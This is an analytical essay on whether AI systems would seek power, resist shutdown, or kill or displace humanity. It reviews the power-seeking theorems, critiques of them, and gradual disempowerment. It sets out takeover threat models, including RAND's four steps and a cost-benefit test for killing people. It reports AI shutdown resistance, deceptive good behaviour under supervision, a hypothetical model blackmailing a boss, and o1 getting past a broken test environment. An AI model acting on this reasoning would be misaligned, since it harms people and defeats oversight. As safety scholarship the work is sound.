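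"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves a result about agents that care about their average reward in the long run. Among the goals made by shuffling rewards between states, at least as many favor ending up elsewhere as favor ending up in any one given final state. The paper's example is the video game Pac-Man without its usual scoring. If Pac-Man moves left, a ghost kills him and the game stops in a single "game over" state. If he moves in another direction, he can still reach thousands of different long-run patterns. For most ways of rewarding the states, he does better by not going left, even though most of these rewards are nothing like the real game's score.

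Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as, roughly, how well it could do from there on average across many goals. If rewards range evenly from 0 to 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect 1/2, while an agent that can choose between two can expect 2/3. Moving toward more power is not always best for most goals, so the claim that most goals favor seeking power is not true by definition. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a case where one route leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The route to less power is still best for two thirds of the goals, because seeking more power can be a detour.

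The theorems are about perfect agents in small, fully known worlds, and no real machine is like that. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, replaces the requirement that the agent be perfect with the requirement that changing its goal can redirect its choice. The paper's simplest case is a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6, picks option A if the number is 1, and otherwise picks B. The rule picks B for five of the six numbers, though it isn't maximizing anything. The result doesn't apply to a "stubborn" rule, which picks A for every number, so it wouldn't apply to a robot that always accepted shutdown, whatever its other goals.

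Avoiding shutdown also takes far less power than taking over. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents which care enough about the future would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they present this as an extrapolation and say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking agents would disempower others. So the theorems support the claim that many different goals give reason to seek power, at least the power to avoid shutdown, but they do not establish how much power agents would seek.

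### What changes when training shapes the goal

A machine's goal isn't chosen at random. Systems are trained to do what their developers want, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward. The counting argument would still matter if training left enough of the goal undetermined.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to show that trained agents can be likely to seek power. They use CoinRun, a video game in which an agent learns to reach a coin, as an example of how training can leave a goal undetermined. During training the coin is always at the end of the level, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" earn the same reward, and training doesn't determine which one the agent learns. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

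Krakovna and Kramar then consider a trained agent in a situation it has never seen, where it can either shut down or carry on. They look at all the goals that would have produced the same behavior in training. Because the agent never visited the new states, their rewards can be shuffled without contradicting the training. Suppose shutdown is best under one of these goals. If the reward for shutdown is swapped with the reward for a state that the agent could keep returning to, the agent now prefers that state, because it can collect the high reward repeatedly. If there are *n* such states, the agent prefers to avoid shutdown under at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the shuffled goals. This is the same fraction as in the robot example, so with three states it is again three in four.

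The argument rests on six simplifying assumptions. The first four are that the agent learns a goal, the possible states and actions are finite, rewards are never negative, and the agent cares a great deal about the future. The last two matter most. One is that the learned goal is a random pick from all the goals that fit the training. The other is that the new situation is so different that the agent can't get back from it to anything it saw in training. Together, these two ensure that training teaches the agent nothing about the choice it now faces.

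Now suppose training does teach the robot something. It fixes the value of shutdown at 0.9, while the values of the kitchen, garage and garden are still left to chance, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Shutdown is best if all three fall below 0.9, which happens about 73 percent of the time, so staying on is best for only 27 percent of goals instead of 75 percent. But with 99 other end states, at least one will almost certainly be above 0.9, and shutdown is best for only about three goals in 100,000. Making shutdown attractive therefore gives little protection when a machine has very many options.

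Training could also teach a general lesson, for example that any outcome the robot reaches by dodging the off switch is bad. The robot would then value all 99 outcomes less, and it would prefer shutdown however many there were. Whether the counting argument applies to a trained machine depends on whether the machine learns such lessons and applies them in new situations.

Thorstad argues that a superintelligence trained on reasonably good data would be no more likely to choose disaster just because there were many disasters to choose from. He gives the example of choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but this doesn't mean that he could easily have become one. If he could also blackmail or murder her, there would be many more ways to reassign the values among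 his options that favor crime, but he would be no more likely to commit a crime.

Thorstad accepts that training can go wrong. An agent that was supposed to minimize the number of visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head, and an agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. But these were very simple systems, and Thorstad expects language models to avoid such mistakes. He asked GPT-4o, which was not the strongest model available to him, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he suggested infecting everyone alive with tumors to speed up the research, a scenario from Russell, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

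The answer shows that the model understood the moral objection, which is some evidence against stories in which a machine takes an instruction absurdly literally. It is much weaker evidence about what a system would do during a long task with real power at stake. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), by Richard Ngo, argues that training could strengthen a bad goal. A capable system with such a goal would behave well as long as it expected its supervisors to penalize it for behaving badly, and the high reward it earned would reinforce the goal behind the good behavior. This argument assumes that the system already has the bad goal, which Thorstad doubts, and neither side can settle that question by counting goals.

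### Gallow's narrower list

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow grants Bostrom the most favorable assumption, that a machine's basic desires are random, and uses decision theory to work out what such a machine would prefer. He finds that it would tend to prefer choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, or give it more choices later. He finds no bias toward the other means on Bostrom's list, and concludes that these three biases give at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default.

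The third bias resembles Turner and colleagues' result, but Gallow concludes much less from it. As Thorstad reports his view, disempowering people might close off options, for example by leaving the machine with fewer agents to interact with. And a machine could prefer to keep its options without preferring to make it as likely as possible that they remain. For example, a robot might decline to walk into the shutdown room but not build a wall around its power supply.

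Defenders of convergence can reply that a bias that is weak in ordinary choices may be strong in unusual ones. If one decision determines whether the machine keeps one option or ninety-nine, the end-state example gives a share of 99 in 100. A machine that controlled people could still interact with them, so the worry about having fewer agents around counts more against killing people than against ruling them. In the wall example, a machine that thinks shutdown likely would gain by making it less likely, unless the drawbacks of the precaution outweighed the benefit. But this reply makes the size of the bias depend on the machine's situation, which is weaker than the default tendency Bostrom claimed.

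Gallow does agree with Bostrom that an agent has reason to preserve its desires. Bostrom argues that a paperclip maximizer would make fewer paperclips if it came to want fewer, so its present goal gives it a reason to prevent that change. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) rejects this, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If that is right, people might be able to correct a machine's goals without resistance. The coffee robot would still have a reason to stay on, because it has to be running to fetch the coffee.

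Sharadin (2024) objects to the idea that power "promotes" almost any goal. He considers two accounts of what promoting a goal means and argues that both of them undermine the worrying conclusions. A defender can avoid the word by asking directly which option a machine would choose, as Tarsney (2025) does in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*

### Where power predicts behavior

Tarsney tries to preserve what is right in the claim. He imagines an agent about whose goals we know almost nothing. It cares about something, but we can't rule out any goal in advance, and it is as likely to favor one outcome as another. It always chooses the option with the best expected result, judged by its own goals. He counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes.

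On this definition, an agent usually has more power alive than dead, because it can do nothing and get the same result as if it had died, and it can do other things as well. Tarsney proves that an agent of this kind is more likely than not to choose an option that includes everything the alternative offers and more. If the option expands its abilities in every direction, as money, energy or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it. It would also accept some small risk to gain that option, which answers the complaint that the claim is trivial because it only shows that agents take power when they have nothing to lose.

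Real choices, however, usually open some possibilities and close others, and then there may be no fact about which option gives more power. Tarsney proves this with a choice that he describes for three or more outcomes. Suppose there are four. Under the first option, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other three become equally likely. Under the second, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. An agent that would be satisfied with every outcome except one prefers the first option, because it can rule that outcome out and be certain of satisfaction, while the second gives it a chance of only 5/6. An agent that wants just one outcome prefers the second option, which gives it a chance of 1/2 instead of 1/3. We can't say which option a machine would choose without knowing how many of the outcomes would satisfy it.

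Tarsney concludes that the convergence claim contains some truth but may predict very little in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful have rivals and power has drawbacks, including the loss of a quiet private life. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Almost any agent that maximizes expected value, whether easy or hard to please, would find such power attractive.

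A warning doesn't need an accurate prediction, and Tarsney is right that a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. But he hasn't shown that the chance is 50/50. He considers an agent whose goal we know nothing about, and he says he doesn't defend orthogonality or the claim that alignment is hard. If developers can usually give machines decent goals, the chance could be much lower.

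A machine that seeks power need not take it from people if they are content to defer to it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together, each so deferential that the group would accept whatever toppings any of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. But when people want something different and won't give way, the machine can get its outcome only if they are unable to prevent it.

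### From having a reason to acting on it

Even if power would help agents achieve almost any goal, Thorstad doubts that they would therefore seek it, because agents usually have more than one goal. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, and he is happy to be paid every month, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Few people would rob a bank to get more money, and very few want to rule the world. An argument about machines has to show that they would be willing to disempower humanity for the sake of their other goals, and he thinks none of the leading arguments does.

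A defender of the claim can answer that Thorstad's scruples are themselves final goals. He cares about other people for their own sake, and orthogonality implies that a machine might not. This answer is fair, but it concedes that whether an agent seeks power depends heavily on its final goals. Even if machines could easily lack scruples, someone still has to show that training is likely to produce such machines.

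Thorstad also thinks that Turner and colleagues' theorem supports the wrong step of the argument. It suggests that a machine already trying to disempower humanity would resist being switched off. That helps to explain why people couldn't easily stop such a machine, but not why it would start. A machine that wanted to save the whales would also have a reason to stay on. A defender has to reply that staying on is often where the conflict begins, because a machine with a harmless goal may come to see the people who can switch it off as obstacles. The theorem does not show how far that conflict would go.

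Thorstad objects to the counting argument with a thought experiment called Dreamland. Suppose developers replace the machine's single shutdown state with a large network of states that it can enter but never leave. Inside, it can move from any state to any other, but it can only do something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the counting argument implies that most goals favor going to Dreamland. Thorstad says defenders of the argument can accept this, in which case the danger is easy to fix. Or they can reply that an intelligent machine would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same, in which case we can learn little about shutdown by counting states either.

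Tarsney's approach handles Dreamland better. A machine can count sheep anywhere, so one that stays outside Dreamland can do everything it could do inside, and more. Dreamland adds only more descriptions of a situation in which the machine can no longer affect the world, as after shutdown. It therefore undermines the argument from counting states, but not the argument about the coffee robot, which can't fetch coffee from Dreamland. Still, it shows that fractions such as 99 in 100 depend on how we divide the world into outcomes, so we should not treat them as probabilities that a real machine will misbehave.

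### Minds without an overriding goal

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) rejects both orthogonality and convergence, at least for language models. He starts from living things, in which knowledge and values evolved together. An animal notices what matters to its survival and ignores most of the rest. Pain, hunger, fear and curiosity each respond to different things, and the animal has no single score that adds them up. When they conflict, one tends to restrain another.

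He thinks that any intelligence that works in the real world has to be like this, because it is impossible to consider everything. In chess, with about 30 possible moves at each turn and about 60 turns in a game, there are roughly 4 × 10^88 sequences of moves, more than the number of particles in the universe. A machine that wanted to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider an endless list of them, including hurricanes, rust, termites, software bugs and nesting birds, and then how its remedies affect one another. For example, if it replaced wood with metal because of termites, it would have more rust.

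Language models avoid this problem by going straight to plausible next steps, which they learned from human writing. Heylighen argues that they learned human values along with the facts, because those values shaped the writing. A language model asked to design a system that maximizes paperclip production will look for suitable machines and materials. It won't suggest human flesh, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible continuation, except perhaps commentary on Bostrom's thought experiment.

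Heylighen's point about search is the weakest part of his argument. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades without examining 10^88 sequences, so a machine could be dangerous without considering every plan, as long as it finds ones that are good enough. Getting money, making allies and avoiding interference are among the most common steps in human plans, so a system that picks plausible steps from human writing should find them easily. Heylighen gives the example of a language model with the goal of saving its user's job, which looks for incriminating material to blackmail the user's boss. He thinks developers can prevent such obvious wrongs with guardrails, but in his example the model already seeks leverage over someone as a means to its goal.

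He also argues that a language model has no drive of its own because its goals come from its users. The coffee robot's goal also comes from its user, but that goal gives it a reason to stay on regardless of who set it.

Heylighen's point about values is stronger. Orthogonality is a claim about what is possible, so a defender can accept everything he says about today's language models and still hold it. But a warning about actual machines depends on what is likely, and a system that has absorbed many human values, each of which can rule out a step, does not much resemble the paperclip maximizer. The best reply is that developers may train this variety away. Heylighen warns that the harder someone pushes a system to maximize one measure, the more it will look for loopholes. He thinks such training is a bad idea because it would make the system less flexible and less intelligent. His opponents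 expect companies to do it anyway if it makes systems better at finishing tasks.

### How much superiority and single-mindedness the argument needs

A machine doesn't have to be superior to humans to have a reason to stay switched on. A robot told to fetch coffee has such a reason, even though anyone can unplug it. To have a reason to take control of humanity, a machine also needs a good enough chance of success, and how good depends on what it would get if it didn't try.

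Suppose full control would be worth 1 to the machine, and a failed attempt to take it would be worth 0 because people would switch the machine off. If people already give it most of what it wants, leaving them in charge might be worth 0.6, so an attempt makes sense only if the chance of success is above 60 percent. If it gets very little under human control, leaving them in charge might be worth only 0.1, and any chance above 10 percent is enough. A machine that is hard to please would therefore try much earlier than a contented one. The argument applies to a contented machine only if it is something close to Bostrom's superintelligence, or at least if people have already handed over most of their defenses.

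Suppose the machine also cares somewhat about people keeping control, so that taking control from them makes the outcome worth 0.5 less to it. The contented machine would not try even if success were certain, because it would end up with 0.5 instead of 0.6. The machine that is hard to please would still try, but only if its chance of success were above 20 percent. The reduction would have to be at least 0.9 to stop that machine from trying even when success was certain.

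The argument can therefore apply even to a machine with a hundred goals. Such a machine could still seek power over humanity if it gave little weight to humans staying in control, or if another goal could always use more resources and so outweighed that. But misalignment alone is not enough because, as Thorstad points out, a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would also be misaligned.

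Modest versions of orthogonality and convergence are both plausible. They make it unsafe to assume that an intelligent machine will leave people in charge, but they don't show that catastrophe is the default outcome, which depends on how training shapes the machine's goals. The danger is greatest when a machine could realistically gain nearly complete control and its goal always gives it a use for more power, as maximizing paperclips would. A robot whose goal is met once it has served a cup of coffee has almost nothing to gain from ruling anyone.

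## Weighing whether killing everyone would serve a machine's goals

A machine that had gained control over humanity to further its goals, whatever they were, could kill everyone, but it would still need a reason to. Butler's machines keep people the way people keep horses and dogs, and the two computers in *Colossus* rule the world without killing everyone. A machine with no grievance would kill people only if doing so served its goals better than the alternatives, or as a side effect of something else it was doing.

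### Why indifference might not protect people

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, has argued against the hope that a machine with nothing against us would let us live. He argues that if the machine is truly indifferent to us and can use more resources, it would have several reasons to kill us.

Living things store energy that the machine could use. Soares estimates from memory that burning a square meter of the biosphere yields about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area. That is a small amount, but the machine could collect it as well as sunlight, and would gain by doing so if the energy is worth more than the effort of collecting it.

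A machine might also kill everyone without going near them. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors to catch all its light, Earth would freeze. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that when AIs use the world's resources for their own ends and don't care about us, "we tend to die as a side effect".

People could also get in the machine's way by sabotaging its equipment or trying to switch it off, but Soares is more concerned about what they could build. Having just made one superintelligence, they could make another with different goals, which might be a serious rival. He thinks it would probably be easier to get rid of people than to protect everything the machine owns against whatever they build next. A skeptic can reply that the machine would be much better than people at building superintelligences, so a rival made by people would start far behind. The machine could also destroy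 the chip factories and leave the people alive.

Yudkowsky and Soares presented their case to a wide public in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It argues that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they predict that if people rush into building such an AI, it will most likely consume Earth for resources in pursuit of some end and wipe out humanity in the process. They don't claim complete certainty, and they compare the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save him.

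*Resources for Chapter 5*, the supplement's introduction to the book's chapter on motive, makes two central points: people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and an AI is unlikely to care about them even a little. The argument depends on both, since a machine might keep people alive either because they were useful or because it cared about them.

*Will AI find us useful to keep around?* gives chess as one example of the first point. A person working with a chess program plays better than a person alone, but worse than the program alone. If a superintelligence wanted advice from many points of view, it could design minds that were more varied than ours and needed fewer resources to run. This argument is persuasive for a machine that can already replace everyone, but a machine that still needs people to run its power stations and chip factories can't reject them for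 being inefficient, because it has nothing better yet.

### A test with four quantities

These reasons pull against the cost of killing and the value of living people, so it helps to put them in one inequality. Killing everyone serves the machine's goal better than leaving them free when

*r* + *h* > *c* + *v*

- *r* is what the machine gains from the resources that people would otherwise use.
- *h* is the loss it expects from human interference if people live, including any rival AI they might build.
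- *c* is the expected cost of trying to kill them, including the chance that the attempt fails.
- *v* is what living people are worth to the machine, because they are useful or because it cares about them.

Each quantity is a share of the most the machine could achieve, so 0.02 means 2 percent of that maximum. The numbers in the table are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

| Case | *r* | *h* | *c* | *v* | Better for the machine |
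|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | near 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.15 | Sparing people |
| Late | 5 × 10^-10 | 10^-6 | 10^-8 | 10^-9 | Killing them |
| Late, with some weight on human survival | 5 × 10^-10 | 10^-6 | 10^-8 | 10^-5 | Sparing them |

In the early case, the machine would gain 0.02 by killing people and lose 0.25, because it depends on their work and an attack might well fail. If it could not keep its power supply running without them, *v* would be close to 1 and killing them would destroy the machine too, as Čapek's robots discover.

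In the late case, the machine has its own industry and very little to fear. Killing everyone gains it only about a millionth of its goal, but that is about 90 times what it gives up. Between the first row and the second, people have become easy to remove and replace, but nobody has mistreated the machine. In the third row, the machine spares people because it gives their survival a weight of one part in 100,000, about ten times what it would gain by killing them.

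Resources hardly matter in the late case, although people often sum up the danger by saying that a machine could use our atoms for something else. If people were harmless, the machine would leave them alone, because the effort of killing them would be 20 times the value of their resources. The resource argument is stronger when people die as a side effect, since the machine then makes no special effort and *c* is zero. Even so, *v* in the second row is twice *r*, so a machine that found people even slightly useful might make the effort to keep them alive. If they were worth exactly nothing to it, any gain would be reason enough to let them die.

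In a 2016 exchange with Yudkowsky, the economist Bryan Caplan accepted that an AI doesn't have to hate people to hurt them. But he saw no reason to think that AI would gain capability very rapidly or become vastly more capable than people, and he thought that "not automatically nice" was a flimsy reason to worry about anyone. In effect, he doubted that we would ever get from the first row to the second. Thinking about motives can't settle whether we will, because that depends on the technology.

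### Confining people instead

The test compares killing people with only one alternative, leaving them free. A machine with enough power could instead confine them, for example to one region without advanced technology, and use the rest of the planet.

Suppose that in the late case, confining everyone at first causes the machine the same loss as killing them, 10^-8, because it has to overpower them either way. Guarding them then adds a loss of 3 × 10^-9, mostly because they might still cause trouble. A machine that values their survival at 10^-9 would still kill them, but one that values it at 10^-8, a thousandth of the weight in the third row, would do better to confine them.

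The larger weight in the third row doesn't guarantee people's freedom either. By leaving people free, the machine would lose an expected millionth of its goal to interference, about a hundred times what it would lose by confining them. If it valued people's survival but not their freedom, it would confine them. To leave them free, it would have to value their freedom at roughly a millionth of its goal or more.

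Confinement might not be miserable. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that if a superintelligence decides to keep humanity, it has no reason not to treat people as well as it can with the resources it sets aside for them. People could then live long and pleasant lives, though permanently disempowered. Someone who warns that AI will be the end of us may mean this, or may mean that everyone dies.

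### How hard an attempt would be

The best-known research on how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone is a 2025 study by RAND, an American research organization that has long worked on nuclear strategy. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led it, described the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined nuclear war, disease and climate change, and counted only the death of the whole species as extinction.

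They concluded that extinction would be very hard for an AI to bring about, but they could not rule it out. They expected some people to survive even a nuclear war fought with every existing warhead, and they judged the other two threats plausible only if an AI overcame major obstacles. None of their scenarios could happen by accident. The AI would have to:

1. adopt extinction as an objective;
2. gain control of the physical systems that create the threat;
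3. persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing;
4. keep going without human support after society began to collapse.

If it lacked any one of these, it would fail. Vermeer still thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

The team asked whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. The study is therefore evidence about *c*, and it supports a high value as long as machines depend on people. Its finding about accidents applies to the three threats it examined, not to a machine that covers the Sun with collectors, which could cause extinction without having it as an objective.

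Existential Risk Observatory's reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, points out that an AI would be in no hurry once people had permanently lost control. This makes it easier to kill everyone, because the machine can wait for better methods and try again if an attempt fails. But if people can never regain control, they are less of a threat, so the machine has less to gain by killing them.

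### The size of the Solar System

Many people find it absurd that a superintelligence would fight over Earth when space is so large. Kornetzke (2026) asks in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence* why a machine would risk a war with eight billion "territorial primates" when nearly everything else within reach is empty. He also objects that people who imagine a machine inventive enough to get past every government rarely consider that it could invent a way to avoid the conflict, such as negotiating, deterring people, making itself indispensable or leaving.

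Yudkowsky replies in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Earth has a radius of about 6.4 million meters and is 150 billion meters from the Sun. Dividing the area of Earth's disk by the area of a sphere at that distance gives 4.5 × 10^-10, so Earth catches about half a billionth of the Sun's output. A machine that enclosed the Sun but left a hole for light to reach Earth would give up that share of the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault could easily afford but would not necessarily send.

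The hole would also have to follow Earth around its orbit. If the machine left a fixed gap along the whole orbit, it would lose about 4 parts in 100,000 of the sunlight, nearly 100,000 times as much as with a moving hole. A machine that gave human survival a weight of 10^-5 would leave the moving hole but not the fixed gap.

A machine would gain less by leaving for other stars than it might seem. *On Eating the Sun* notes that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and that the next star is about 4.25 light-years away. The machine would also start on Earth, so getting material from anywhere else would take time. If it expected to use its resources for ten billion years, and avoiding Earth delayed everything by ten years, it would lose about a billionth of its total, roughly twice the value of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Like the table, this is only an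 illustration of how a short delay can matter to a machine with very long plans.

These amounts are tiny, and they give a reason to kill everyone only to a machine that always wants a little more. Yudkowsky acknowledges his assumption that at least one superintelligence would want all the sunlight and not be content with a few gigawatts. If an AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, the company that built it would call this a failure and build another. He also argues that training machines to solve hard problems makes them tenacious. In one computer security test, OpenAI's language model o1 had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but a bug in the test kept the program from starting. The model found another route through a misconfigured part of the system and started a new copy of the program with a command to print the text.

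That is good evidence that training can produce persistence, but o1's goal was limited, like the coffee robot's, and it had no use for all the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky argues more persuasively that a machine that exerts little effort could build one that exerts much more to work for it, so the first machine's limits might not carry over to its successors.

Kornetzke also suggests that a machine obsessed with knowledge would value the biosphere, since destroying it would be like burning the only copy of a library that took four billion years to write. This might protect life, though not necessarily for long, because a machine that wanted only the information could record every genome and ecosystem and then use the originals for something else.

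Kornetzke is right, however, that killing everyone has to serve the machine's goals better than every other option open to it. Yudkowsky's reply doesn't show that it does. His arithmetic is enough to answer the narrow claim he addresses, that machines that don't care about us will still leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so large.

### Trade with a superintelligence

Perhaps people could trade with the machines for sunlight. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky gives an example in which Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either batch. If each makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes 15 hot dogs and 60 buns, and trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's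 45 hot dogs, both countries have the same food as before, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

Freedonia saves one hour by trading with Sylvania. If it could save two hours by seizing Sylvania's land, and lost nothing by doing so, it would do better to seize the land. Yudkowsky makes the same point about sunlight. Trade would save us only if people could turn Earth's share of the light into something worth more to the superintelligence than what it could make with that light itself, which would be rather surprising.

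Ricardo's theory also assumes that the weaker side is free to refuse to trade. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that in the original model, a country that doesn't trade supports itself, while under a conqueror, refusing could mean death. Horses did not own themselves, so they had no say in what happened when cars replaced them. Soares notes that the number of horses fell sharply, and that many of those left are alive because people like having them around.

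The case for human labor is stronger when people remain in charge. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people are unlikely to share the fate of horses, because they are far from perfect substitutes for AIs and can specialize and trade with them. It relies partly on people owning the AIs and spending the gains on things that other people make, and it concedes that history supports its conclusion but doesn't prove it. Even then, people may not earn enough to live on. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* notes that comparative advantage doesn't determine how the two sides divide the gains from trade, and *On comparative advantage and AGI* argues that having useful work doesn't ensure that people flourish.

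Trade is one part of *v* for a machine deciding whether to kill people. It can protect them while the machine needs things that only they can supply, but it offers little protection once the machine can make those things itself with fewer resources.

### Ants, bees and jellyfish

A reader of Caplan's post quoted the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who expects very intelligent AIs to be interested mostly in one another, as people are mostly interested in other people. He says that we are much smarter than ants but kill only the few that invade our homes, and that all the ants in the world still weigh about as much as all the people. Another reader replied that ants do useful ecological work, and that people might be the only threat on Earth to such an AI, while ants have never been a threat to us.

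Ants are also safe because we don't want most of the places where they live. When we do want one, say for a parking lot, we rarely check for ants first. The comparison supports Schmidhuber only if the machine's projects leave most of Earth alone.

Other species give a more hopeful picture. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away and find rodents more easily near the monkeys. People protect bees because they need them for pollination. We mostly avoid jellyfish and ignore plankton. Some people conclude that unequal parties usually cooperate with, avoid or ignore each other. In their view, greater capability need not change this, because it makes both killing people and avoiding them easier. For example, divers with a device that could kill whole schools of jellyfish might use it only on the ones they met.

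This is a good objection to the late case in the table, where *h* is a hundred times as large as *c*. A more capable machine would find people easier to kill, but they would also be less able to harm it. If *h* fell to 10^-9 while the other numbers stayed the same, the machine would spare people. Nobody knows whether *h* or *c* would fall faster.

However, the choice of species makes coexistence look safer than it is. Bees would have less protection if machines could pollinate crops more cheaply. People have wiped out many rainforest plants and animals without hostility, because they wanted the land. Jellyfish, unlike people, can't build a rival to the more powerful side. The comparisons show that a great difference in power doesn't always lead to extermination, but we can't infer from them how often it would with machines, whose goals may be unlike those of any animal.

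### What a little kindness would buy

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, questions the assumption that the machine would be completely indifferent to humans. The only highly intelligent minds we know are human, and their values vary widely and include some kindness. He estimates that kindness makes up more than a millionth of what people care about, and finds it striking that anyone is confident AI systems will have a million times less. He argues that the messier a machine's preferences are, the more likely it is that at least a trillionth of them are kind.

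Such small shares could matter because keeping people alive might take very little energy. Yudkowsky calculates that a human body runs on 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would keep everyone going. That is about two parts in 10^15 of the Sun's output, so a trillionth would supply it nearly 500 times over. A trillionth would not be enough to guard people in the confinement example, though. It would also not make up for the hole that lets sunlight reach Earth, which gives up about 450 times that much energy. A millionth would make up for the lost sunlight about 2,000 times over, but in the late case it would barely make up for the risk of leaving people free.

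Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that an AI that cares a little about humans is unlikely to care in the right way. They imagine an AI with millions or billions of preferences, one of which is that free people get what they want. Its other preferences would distort this one, just as people who love nature might still want to edit out the parasites that eat animals alive. The AI might grant every wish until someone wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people forever to the values of the 2020s, or value all living things nearly equally and build a paradise for nematodes because there are so many of them.

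Yudkowsky and Soares's examples show that being cared about a little could be terrible. But people are still alive in several of them, so they are better evidence that the future would go badly than that everyone would die. Yudkowsky and Soares say the examples are illustrations and that they don't expect events to get even that far. They also think confining humanity to a "terrarium" would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale, because people could otherwise have filled the stars with life. But most people would care a great deal whether they and their families were alive in the terrarium or dead.

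Schwitzgebel, who defends the right of AI persons to rebel, agrees in *Humble Superintelligence* (2026) that superintelligent AI would bring a significant chance of human extinction, but he doesn't think extinction is almost certain. He thinks such machines might be worthy descendants that preserve much of what matters in humanity, and that people might design them to be humble, cautious and multilateral. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* takes a more optimistic view than Yudkowsky and Soares of whether machines whose motives stay alien to ours would turn down chances to take power, but it calls relying on them to do so extremely dangerous.

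Christiano thinks an AI takeover would be reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, with a chance closer to 50 percent than 99. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, roughly estimates that if a misaligned AI took over, there would be about a 40 percent chance of it killing more than half of all people and about a 20 percent chance of it killing more than 99 percent. He expects many such machines to spare people out of slight kindness, or because other powerful agents might reward them for it. These are personal judgments, and Greenblatt says it would be "totally insane" to depend on a machine's reasons for sparing us.

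## Checking for displacement without a decision to kill

People could lose control of their future without any machine deciding what to do with them, so someone looking for a machine with a motive to kill would not find one. Butler described such a loss of control in 1863, and the falling births in *R.U.R.* suggest how it might end. In the modern version, people hand work, decisions and resources to more capable systems, one sensible step at a time, until their institutions no longer depend on people.

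In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of how this could happen. They argue that institutions serve people fairly well partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other reason is that institutions need people to work, pay taxes and fight, which limits how badly they can treat people. We hardly notice this dependence because every society has had it.

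### How institutions stop needing people

Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, and for over a century about 60 percent of GDP has gone to labor. Shops sell coffee because people want it and have money, and most people have money because they work. If AI systems did the work instead, wages would shrink, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to switch because AI systems don't tire, are easy to copy, and don't require employers to pay minimum wages or payroll taxes. Once people expect machines to take over an occupation, fewer will train for it, which speeds up the change. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants, so the early stages may look like ordinary rivalry between workers.

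Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the damage it could do. If AI systems wrote, recommended and passed on most of what circulates, a harmful idea could outlive the communities it destroyed. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behavior in models from other companies. But Sydney spread largely because people found it fascinating, so even though machines helped preserve this piece of culture, it still depended on people.

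A government needs taxpayers, as well as soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did most of the policing, the government would lose much less by ignoring its citizens. Elections might continue while AI systems drafted the laws, interpreted them and advised the politicians who voted on them.

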